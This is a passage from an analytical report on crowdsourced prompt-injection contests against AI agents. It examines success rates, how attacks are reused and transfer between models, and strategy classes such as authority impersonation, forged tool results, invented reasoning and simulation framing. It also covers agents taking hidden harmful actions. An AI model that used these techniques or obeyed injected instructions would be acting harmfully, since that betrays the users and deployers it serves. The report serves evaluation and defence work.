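Sharing a fixed sum changes the organiser's costs more than the participant's incentives. Each additional success lowers the payment for all the others, but the person who submits it gains a full share and bears only a small part of that loss. In 2025 only the first 15,000 successes counted towards the proportional prizes, which kept the payment for each from falling below a dollar and gave people another reason to submit early.

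Some rules reward variety directly. For the over-refusal prizes, Gray Swan required each participant's entries to differ meaningfully from one another, even when they targeted different models or behaviours. At its small DEF CON contest in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most interested a panel of judges, and said that the event rewarded creativity and persistence over speed. Under either approach, a near-copy earns its author nothing. But someone has to decide what counts as different or interesting, which is manageable for a small contest and much harder for 62,000 successful attacks. Large contests therefore rely mostly on removing duplicates afterwards, which catches only some of them.

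Prize rules don't explain all the repetition. LLMail-Inject's scoring counted the levels a team had solved, so a second success on the same level earned no points. Yet more than half of its submissions repeated an earlier text. Many teams presumably tried one email on several levels, or sent it again hoping the model would respond differently.

### A few people supply most of the attacks

Participants' effort was very uneven, which the averages in the table at the start of this section don't show. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of attempts, 88% of submissions and 88% of successes. Those 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, and the other 414 averaged about 80. The 2025 challenge isn't exactly comparable, but its ten highest-ranked participants, about one in 200 entrants, produced at least 14% of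 successes.

The most reusable attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios, and they describe five. Four participants each wrote one whole group, and these four groups cover the most scenarios. The widest-ranging one contains 63 attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, which covers only three scenarios but contains 19 attacks, more than any group except the widest-ranging one.

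A single discovery can noticeably change a model's results. The number of successful attacks on two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants found templates that worked widely. If the people who found them had not taken part, both models might have looked more robust.

Dziemian and colleagues defend their comparison between models by pointing out that most models faced similar numbers of attackers, and that models with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. This addresses the concern that some models attracted more people, but it doesn't show that the 50 most active people divided their time evenly between models. Those 50 people's choices affected the totals far more than the choices of a hundred occasional visitors. The random aliases make deliberate favouritism unlikely, but a skilled attacker could still stay with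 whichever anonymous model their attacks were working on.

An evaluator who wants to find out whether a model can be broken needs a few very good attackers, and a large open contest is one way to find them. The concentration matters more when estimating how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because the results depend so heavily on 50 people. The number of entrants is a poor guide in either case, since a contest with twice as many casual visitors could produce almost the same data.

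### Whether players reuse attacks they have suffered

When nine people submit nearly the same text, they may have invented it separately, learned it elsewhere or copied one another. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have written similar templates because they knew the same techniques. To prevent copying during a contest, Gray Swan forbids Arena participants to share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes. In 2025, submissions also had to stay private for 30 days after the event.

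Tensor Trust had the opposite arrangement. Each player of this online game guarded a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and a secret access code. Other players tried to break in by submitting text, and if the model's whole reply was "access granted", the attacker took 5% or 10% of the balance. The owner could then see every attack on the account, including its full text, the model's reply and the amount lost. The designers wanted players to repair their defences, but also expected them to reuse the attacks.

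Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured how often players reused attacks they had received. They used the game's complete record of 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024, of which about 416,000 targeted other players and the rest were tests. In 245,829 cases, a player received an attack text for the first time. For each case, the researchers drew up to five comparison texts that the player had not received, but that other people had sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with similar balances and the same model. They then checked whether the player used each text against anybody in the following week. They compared texts for the same player at the same moment, since very active players both send and receive more attacks, which would distort a simple comparison between players.

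Players later used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of the comparison texts. After adjusting for each text and its popularity, Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points. Players reused only 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them. They reused 7.4% of the attacks that made the model reveal the access code, and in most of those cases the attacker had soon entered the code and taken the money.

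In near-misses, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose judged that 98% of a sample of these replies granted access fully or partly. But players reused only 1.0% of near-misses, a rate that Chen and colleagues could not distinguish from that for ordinary failures after adjustment. Players instead copied the attacks that the scoring had rewarded, which suggests that a contest's scoring rule affects which attacks spread as well as which ones people submit.

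Players who had just lost money to an attack were no more likely to attack someone in the next week than players who had just repelled one. The outcome did affect which text they used if they attacked. Players who had sent at least 50 attacks in the week before were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack they had received than a failed one, compared with 0.4 points for those who had sent none. Of the 3,244 people who ever attacked another player, only six began with a text they had received.

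Copied attacks still made up a substantial part of the game's successes. Of the attacks that Chen and colleagues classified, 8.9% used text that the attacker had received before first using it, but these made up 23.2% of the successful ones. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Only a third of the reuse included an attack on the player who had sent the text.

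Players also repaired their defences. They returned to the game within a week of a breach in only 27% of cases, but changed their defence in 78% of those. Similar attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against that player, relative to other defenders. This last figure comes from only 203 breaches, which overrepresent heavily used attacks and experienced players.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that players learned an attack from their own history rather than from, say, a friend. Chen and colleagues checked this by looking at other texts that the same attacker was sending to other people at about the same time. The victims hardly ever used those texts, so private contact is an unlikely explanation. Some of the reuse comes from pairs of players who attacked each other repeatedly, and excluding them reduces the main estimate from 8.8 to 5.4 points. The money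 was virtual and the models are old. In a paid contest with private submissions, players can't learn attacks from their own history in this way, so the 23.2% is not an estimate of copying on the Arena. The study does show how quickly a crowd's attacks can become less varied when its members can see what works. About four-fifths of the reuse of successful attacks over two weeks took place on the first day.

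### Fewer people who can attack agents

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk. In 2024 the targets were mostly chatbots, and the best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking them. Contestants could break some open models within minutes, and they usually broke even the better-protected models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Models have since become more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. Fredrikson told Kahn that the Discord community has not shrunk, but only because the company works hard to keep people engaged.

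The entry figures fit his account. The 2025 challenge attracted almost 2,000 people, and the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena attracted 464. But the later contest was shorter, had less than a quarter of the prize money and omitted direct attacks through chat. Both prize pools come to about $86 per entrant, so the smaller prizes alone may explain the drop. Gray Swan may also be reducing the number of public contestants by hiring some of the best ones.

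Newer contests give conflicting evidence about how much skill an entrant needs. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), in which participants used coding agents to break into computer networks, required traditional hacking skills as much as knowledge of AI. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) advertises a game that anyone who can type can play, with a $100,000 prize pool. But CrowdStrike, a security company, built the game to introduce people to these attacks, and a beginner who enjoys it may not be able to break a well-defended commercial agent. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

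Gray Swan designed its relaunched Arena partly to train such people. The Arena offers beginners' challenges that stay open between major contests and training certificates that participants can use to show their skills. The rules require a person to direct each agent being tested, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

The relaunch opened with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, or IPI Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring its $300,000 in prizes, about as much as Gray Swan had paid out in all its contests by the time of the 2025 DEF CON event. Attracting scarce attackers may now require a larger pool, or the sponsors may just have more to spend. New scenarios appear each week through 2 November 2026, so final results can't come before then. If participation recovers, that alone won't show whether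 a lack of skill or insufficient prize money had kept people away, because the contest offers both more training and more prize money.

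## What an attack success rate from a contest measures

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of tries. Organisers usually explain what they accept as a success, but they count tries differently, which can change the rate severalfold. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The second figure leaves out drafts that participants abandoned, so it partly reflects how well they judge their own work.

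Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts. This is the more natural way to estimate how well a model resists attacks, but it makes the rate depend on how people work. Someone who submits twenty drafts and breaks the model only with the last has a success rate of 5%. Someone who thinks for an hour and breaks the same model with a single message has a rate of 100%, although the model is equally weak against both.

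### One contest, several rates

The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge recorded about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, but it divides successes by user sessions, not attempts. Both figures could be right if a session can include several attempts. The 12.7% rate would then imply about 490,000 sessions of three or four attempts each, which is plausible.

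The paper's chart of individual models runs from 1.5% to 6.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. That range fits the 3.4% much better than the 12.7%. An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so the 12.7% must come from a different calculation. Perhaps it averages the rates of the 44 scenarios, so that an easy scenario with few attempts counts as much as a hard one with many.

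The same contest also produced a rate of 100%, because participants achieved every target behaviour on every model at least once. The summary of a talk by Zou, one of the organisers, in *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both "100% attack success rates" and one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Without the 4%, a reader could take the 100% to mean that every attack on an agent succeeds.

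| Contest | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Attempts | 3.2% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Submissions | 12.8% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Models, counting one success as a break | 100% |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Attempts | 3.4% |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | User sessions, by the paper's definition | 12.7% |
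| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Target behaviours on each model, counting one success as a break | 100% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a success rate is an estimate, and that researchers should first say what it estimates. That requires defining success, specifying a set of harmful goals, describing the attackers' conditions and setting a rule for combining repeated tries. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the judging is accurate enough in both cases.

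One of their examples is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreak methods, which scored 89% and 31%. The first had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single try. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

Developers' own figures are no easier to compare. VentureBeat explained why OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with a figure of 31.5% from Anthropic. OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks, so higher is better, while Anthropic's figure is the success rate per attempt of an attacker that adapted to the model across 129 browser environments, so lower is better. Rates can also vary widely for a single model. In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's published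 figures for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on which part of the product the attacker targets.

### Rates by model and by type of attack

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's smaller models came close to Opus, with 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Across all 13 models, the attack success rate had a weak and not statistically significant correlation with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

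The success rate also varied with the kind of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used software tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Without those scenarios it would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin. Three other models couldn't process images, so they never faced the computer-use scenarios. A model's overall rate therefore depends partly on which scenarios it faced and how many attempts each one drew.

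Success rates can vary widely between scenarios even when each scenario gets the same number of attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a newer contest, held in March and April 2026, in which entrants submitted attacking and defending programs built on one small open model. It also reports a baseline test with 50 attacks in each of 21 scenarios. The success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three with no successes. An organiser could get almost any average from this model by choosing different scenarios.

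The 2025 challenge offers the only large comparison between attack types in these contests. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The difference was greatest when the goal was a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect ones 36.8%. The gap probably reflects a real weakness, because an agent has to read outside material to do its job. But participants didn't try both kinds of attack on the same tasks. One category of scenarios, in which attackers tried to make the agent adopt a harmful objective, had only direct attacks.

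These two figures can't be rates per attempt, because both are higher than the overall average of 3.4%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. The difference between the 27.1% from 2025 and the 3.2% from the later contest, which used only indirect attacks, therefore doesn't show that agents became eight times more resistant. The later contest also tested newer models and usually required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

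All of these models now have successors. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark figures for models current in July 2026. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the Gray Swan Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It also finds that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to new attacks.

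Results from live contests are scarcer. Gray Swan's news page lists no write-up of a later contest between March and August 2026. The rates from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena are therefore still the most detailed available, though they describe old models.

### What 0.5% means over many attempts

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

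1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.005, an attacker with K = 100 tries would break Opus 4.5 with probability 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

The contest's data show that the assumption of independence is wrong. If participants spread their 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main waves, each scenario received about 324 attempts. At a 0.5% success rate per independent attempt, each scenario would have an 80% chance of yielding at least one success. Participants should therefore have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13.

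Uneven effort may explain some of the shortfall. But at that rate, a scenario would have at least an even chance of staying unbroken only if it received fewer than about 140 attempts. Uneven effort could explain the whole shortfall only if most of the 24 unbroken scenarios received that few, while nearly all the attempts went to the 13 broken ones. More likely, Opus 4.5 was weak in some scenarios and much stronger in others.

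If attempts were spread evenly, the 13 broken scenarios received about 4,200 of them. Opus 4.5's roughly 60 successes then give a rate of 1.4% in those scenarios and zero in the rest. A hundred attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success in a breakable scenario and almost no chance in the others. For a scenario chosen at random, the chance is about 27% instead of 39%. An attacker who knows where the model is weak therefore does far better than the average rate suggests, while one who needs a particular action from a well-defended agent may get nowhere. Still, zero successes in 324 attempts doesn't prove that a scenario is safe, since a true success rate of 0.9% would produce that result about one time in 20.

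Attempts also depend on one another because people revise and reuse their attacks. A hundred versions of an attack that doesn't work are closer to one failure than to a hundred separate ones, and once somebody finds a template that works, a run of successes follows.

Tests that count repeated attempts show the same shortfall. On a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier gives 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, which would be 38% if the attempts were independent. The benchmark's single-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 is about nine times the model's contest rate, because the benchmark uses "very strong" attacks and the contest average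 includes every participant's failed attempts.

The single-attempt rate therefore can't be converted into a rate for repeated attempts without knowing how the successes are distributed across scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by putting 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models 49 times each, under various settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Under most settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded. But as the output became more random, the successes were spread over more of the requests, so more requests succeeded at least once. Two models with the same single-attempt rate in a contest could likewise differ greatly in how many scenarios a persistent attacker would break.

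### From the contest to real attacks

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that 0.5% is a serious rate because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the contest rate applies to attacks, and most emails and web pages aren't attacks. If an agent reads 2,000 items a day and one in a thousand contains an attack of average contest quality, a 0.5% rate means one success every 100 days. The contest doesn't measure how common real attacks are. Real attacks also wouldn't be independent trials, because a criminal who finds one text that works can send it to everyone who uses the same model, and many agents may then fail together.

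Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The contest did raise the rates by letting participants see the conversation and the target action, and by always delivering their text to the agent. Outside the contest, an attacker who emails a stranger can't be sure that an agent will open the message.

The absence of the vendors' filters probably raised the rate too. The organisers also disabled extended reasoning, or "thinking", on most models, to be fair to models without it. This may have raised those models' rates, because Kimi K2 resisted attacks somewhat better with thinking in a later test, but evidence from one model is weak.

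But other features push the rate down. The denominator includes all the beginners' failures and the experts' discarded drafts, whereas a competent criminal can practise on a private copy of an agent and send victims only the version that works. The ban on scripts, the single-turn limit and the hidden model names also held participants back.

Requiring concealment also lowers the rate. Only about a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the model judge, so it must have taken such actions in roughly 2% of attempts.

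Some influences raise the contest's success rate and others lower it, so "upper bound" is too strong. The term fits the generous information that participants had, but not their skill as attackers. GPT-Red had a much higher success rate in the same arena, so the human rate can't be the maximum, although OpenAI adds that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general. The contest rate is best read as the average result of these particular people's efforts under these rules.

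Some other problems could move a model's rate either way:

- **Late arrivals.** OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate, presumably because participants already had attacks that worked. GPT-5.1 joined the later contest at the start of its second main wave. It too faced experienced attackers, but it missed the first wave's scenarios, which may have been easier or harder.
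- **Single runs.** The organisers ran each attack once, although a model may respond differently to the same text a second time. Over thousands of attempts, lucky and unlucky runs should roughly cancel out. With only 60 successes, as for Opus 4.5, they may not.
- **Duplicates.** If somebody sent the same text ten times and it worked once, removing the repeats turns a rate of 10% into either 0% or 100%, depending on which copy remains.
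- **Judging errors.** These matter most for the strongest models, since 60 wrongly accepted attacks would be enough to double Opus 4.5's rate.

### Whether the ranking is sounder than the rates

Dziemian and colleagues accept that readers should not treat their absolute rates as measures of security in real use, but they defend the ranking of the models. They note that the models faced similar numbers of attackers, that the ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest, and that every model except GPT-5.1 received at least as many attempts as participants had needed to find the most productive attacks on the weaker models. This comparison is better than one between two contests because the models faced the same crowd and the same judging rules at about the same time.

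The defence is convincing at the extremes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, and it's hard to see how uneven effort alone could produce such a gap when both models were hidden behind random names. When the team later ran one stored set of attacks on all the models, which removes the problem of uneven effort, Opus 4.5 again did best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the worst.

The size of the gap is less certain. If the contest had counted every harmful action, concealed or not, the rates would have been about 16% and 2%, a ratio of eight to one. Those rates are better for estimating how often an agent will do damage, while the rates that count only concealed actions are more useful to someone who relies on users to notice the damage.

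Models with adjacent ranks may not differ at all. Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.3 percentage points above Sonnet 4.5's. If each model had received 15,000 attempts, that gap would amount to 45 successes, and one busy participant with a good template could supply most of them. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this. The interval for tool-using agents, for example, runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, about as narrow as if every attempt were an independent trial. But 50 people made most of the attempts, so the main uncertainty is how the results would have differed with another 50. Resampling whole participants instead of single attempts would give wider intervals that better reflect this uncertainty.

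The contest also ranked models rather than complete products. Switching off the filters allowed the models to be compared on equal terms, but it put any developer that relies more on filters than on training at a disadvantage. The complete products might rank in a different order. CAISI suggests that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. That seems fair for a choice between the top and the bottom of the table, provided that buyers look at the results for the kind of agent they plan to use. Even Opus 4.5 was nearly twice as vulnerable in computer use, at 1.1%, as in tool use, at 0.6%.

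### The claim that every model failed

The most quotable result of both contests is that attackers broke every model, and one success against each model is enough to establish this. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as this kind of existence proof, which needs no success rate. If a developer claimed that its agent was immune to injection, one successful attack on that agent in the contest data would refute the claim.

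The finding that every model failed is almost no help in comparing them, because a contest of this size will break nearly any model, whether poor or excellent. A model ten times as robust as Opus 4.5 would have an attack success rate of 0.05%. If attempts were independent, 12,000 of them would still have a more than 99% chance of breaking it at least once.

It also conceals a large difference between the two contests. Participants achieved every target behaviour on every model in 2025, but in the later contest they failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. Some of the difference may be progress, but participants in 2025 also made far more attempts, an average of about 1,860 per model and scenario, compared with about 324 per scenario for Opus 4.5.

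For close to 100% of target behaviours, at least one of ten attacks on the 2025 models succeeded. The organisers had chosen those attacks because they had already worked in the contest. Press coverage sometimes made this result sound worse than it was. The Decoder, for example, wrote that nearly every attack on these models succeeds after ten tries.

Dziemian also reports that participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate, so more effort always produced more successes. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, because a participant can add successes by reusing one good template across scenarios. All the successes against Opus 4.5 came from 13 scenarios. Gray Swan has a commercial reason to emphasise universal failure, since it sells testing and protection for agents, and Dziemian's post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. CAISI gives a more balanced account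 of the same data, reporting that participants broke every model but that the models "differed sharply" in how often.

A contest in which no attack succeeds calls for the same caution. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. He took this as a sign that developers' training against injection was having an effect, but still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts had been independent, no successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack that people tried, and a more skilled attacker might try something else.

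## How strong, repeatable and varied the collected attacks are

The number of successful attacks in a contest is a poor guide to their quality. An attack may have worked once by luck, work only on a weak model, repeat an idea used in dozens of other entries, or fail on the next model released. Organisers can test for these problems by sending the same text to the same model again (repeatability), sending it to other models (transfer), grouping similar attacks (variety), and running the stored set on later models to see how long it stays useful.

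### Repeatability

An attack can work on one run and fail on the next, but the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena counted an attack as successful if it worked once. Dziemian and colleagues later reran the 2,679 attacks in their benchmark once on each model, including the model each attack had originally broken. Many failed against that original model. At least half of the attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models worked on them again, about the same share as for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

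The rerun result for Claude Opus 4.5 is reassuring, even though nearly half of the attacks may have failed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on that model and succeeded about 60 times. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of working, the contest would still have produced about 60 successes, but rerunning the 44 successful attacks in the benchmark would most likely have produced none. At least half worked again, so many of them must have exploited a real weakness.

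Each attack was rerun only once, so it isn't clear whether, for example, half the attacks work nearly every time and the rest almost never, or all of them work about half the time. The difference matters to a developer trying to reproduce and fix a failure, but less to a criminal, who can send a text that works half the time to three agents and have an 88% chance that at least one obeys. Dziemian and colleagues say several runs per attack would have been better but were impractical at this scale. The contest didn't apply the standard used by OpenAI's safety bounty, which pays only for behaviour that recurs at least half the time.

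Bazinska and colleagues selected 210 attacks for Lakera's b3 benchmark by ranking the successful ones by their average score across all seven models and repeated runs. An attack that succeeded only because of one lucky run would almost never be selected.

Tests of new models also repeat each attack. Each application has 21 attacks, and each attack runs five times at each of the three levels of defence, for 3,150 runs per model. The resulting scores are much steadier than scores from single runs. However, their confidence intervals reflect only the randomness in the model's replies, and would be wider if they also allowed for the chance that other players would have written different attacks.

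### Transfer

The reruns on the original models were part of a larger experiment. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that broke each of the 13 contest models and ran them on all 13, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without thinking. In the resulting grid, each row is a source model, which the attacks broke in the contest, and each column is a target model, on which they were rerun. Each cell gives the share of attacks that worked.

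| Attacks that had broken | Number in the benchmark | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1–5% | Above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on robust models usually worked on weak ones too, but the reverse was rare. The row for Opus 4.5 has so few attacks that a single one changes a cell by more than two percentage points. The zero for Qwen3 VL is more reliable because it is based on 276 attacks. If those were independent, the true rate would probably be below about 1.1%.

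Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak model. That is plausible, but the grid can't confirm it because it pools all the scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in only about a third of the scenarios in the main waves. Every attack in its row therefore comes from those scenarios, which may have been easier for any attacker on any model. Separating the strength of an attack from the weakness of its scenario would require comparing attacks that broke Opus 4.5 with attacks that broke Qwen3 VL in the same scenario.

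Some of the pattern could also come from participants reusing attacks. They were free to try a text that had worked on one model against the others, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer figures. Some of the 44 attacks may have broken several weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus 4.5.

The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge showed the same asymmetry with mostly older models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks that had broken OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did. Zou put the share of attacks that transfer at 15–50%, which presumably depends on the pair of models. The asymmetry appeared in two contests with different models and scenarios, so it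 is unlikely to be an accident of either.

### What a buyer of attacks should look for

Successful attacks on robust models are scarce and work on more targets, so they should be worth more to anyone who buys or commissions attack data. At the contest's success rates, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer who pays a flat price per success will therefore get mostly attacks on less robust models.

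The benchmark's 2,679 attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL but only 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, which is about 67 successes. At least 22 of those 67 came from the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5, and at least 15 more came from the 150 that had broken Sonnet 4.5. The other 2,485 attacks produced at most 30 successes, a rate of about 1.2%. For a developer whose model is as robust as Opus 4.5, only a few dozen of the attacks are useful.

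Before paying, a buyer would want to know which model each attack broke, how often it worked on reruns and how many other models it broke. Attacks on weak models are useful, most obviously to someone deploying one of those models, but even a large set of them is poor value for testing a robust model.

Weak attacks can also distort a comparison between models. Bazinska and colleagues tested how much b3's ranking depended on their choice of attacks. The ranking stayed the same when they scored each model without the attacks that players had written against it, and it changed little when they tripled the number of attacks. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the attacks for ten new applications, and rewrite those versions for the original ten. The ranking on the new applications had a correlation of 0.75 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. After the second rewrite, the correlation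 on the original applications was only 0.57. The tasks were the same as at the start, so damage to the attacks probably caused most of that change.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the check probably covered only a handful of the benchmark's 34 models. Bazinska and colleagues report that about 90% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.57. That is about right for seven models, but with all 34, a random ranking would almost never reach 0.57.

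### Variety

Exact copies are easy to find, but to find near-copies an organiser needs a measure of resemblance. Gray Swan's researchers used text embeddings in both contests. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in this case, so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two attacks, their cosine similarity is

a · b / (|a| |b|).

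It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

Dziemian and colleagues linked any two successful attacks with a similarity above 0.8, then grouped attacks connected by a chain of such links into families. Five families of near-identical texts spanned at least three scenarios. The largest contains 63 simulation attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Their average similarity is 0.92, so they are close to being one text with the harmful action swapped. The other four families contain six to 19 attacks each.

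Together the five families contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the benchmark. The other 96% may also include near-copies, because the search ignored those that stayed within one or two scenarios. Linking can also make a family look more uniform than it is. If one attack resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three join the same family, even if the first and third have little in common. Three of the smaller families have average similarities of only 0.83 to 0.85, which suggests that some of their attacks are linked only through others.

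For the 2025 contest, the researchers set the threshold at 0.9 and linked only attacks on different target behaviours. They found that most attacks were specific to one behaviour and one model, but a significant minority worked widely. One short template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, succeeded on 58% of all behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Because the thresholds differ, the numbers of families can't show which contest produced more varied attacks.

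Two attacks can use the same strategy in different words, so Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attacks by strategy. A language model described the strategies in each attack, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. An embedding model and a clustering program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another language model and then the researchers reduced to 27 classes. The classes include impersonation of someone in authority, forged tool results, invented reasoning and false urgency.

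The average attempt combined four attack classes. About half the attempts gave a justification for the harmful action, and about 40% impersonated an authority or the user. Participants therefore relied heavily on a few general ideas but carried them out in many different ways.

Success rates for nearly all the strategy classes lie between 3.0% and 4.3%, close to the contest's overall 3.2%. This doesn't show that the choice of strategy hardly matters, because each attempt counts towards about four classes, which pulls their rates together. The team also didn't correct for people who used one strategy repeatedly, so the rates partly reflect who used each strategy.

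Invented reasoning had the highest success rate in this contest and was already one of the common successful strategies in 2025. But when the team reran the stored attacks on all the models, it worked 27% of the time, slightly less often than forged tool calls and forged conversation, which worked around 30% of the time. The best strategies also varied with the kind of agent, and only one class of strategy ranked in the top three for more than one kind. So an evaluator who collects attacks only on coding agents would probably miss much of what works best on agents that read email or operate a screen.

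### How long attacks stay useful

Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the 2025 contest. Across the 19 models tested, a single attack per target behaviour broke 20–60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour broke close to 100% for most models, and a hundred did so for nearly all. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part in the contest.

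Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reported that attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 63% of the time within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with up to 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In May 2026, Anthropic published lower figures in its system card for Opus 4.8 (a system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model). With thinking on, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 15.9% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 9.6% against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. The system card's figures cover only indirect attacks, while the 63% may include direct ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

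Anthropic says that its latest models have largely saturated the benchmark and that the remaining differences between them are noisy. The size of the test supports this, since each of its 19 scenarios is worth about five percentage points, more than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Fourteen months after the contest began, its attacks could no longer reliably rank Anthropic's models, though they may still work on other developers' models. In its comparison of four developers' safety documents, VentureBeat lists the benchmark for Anthropic but an internal evaluation for OpenAI.

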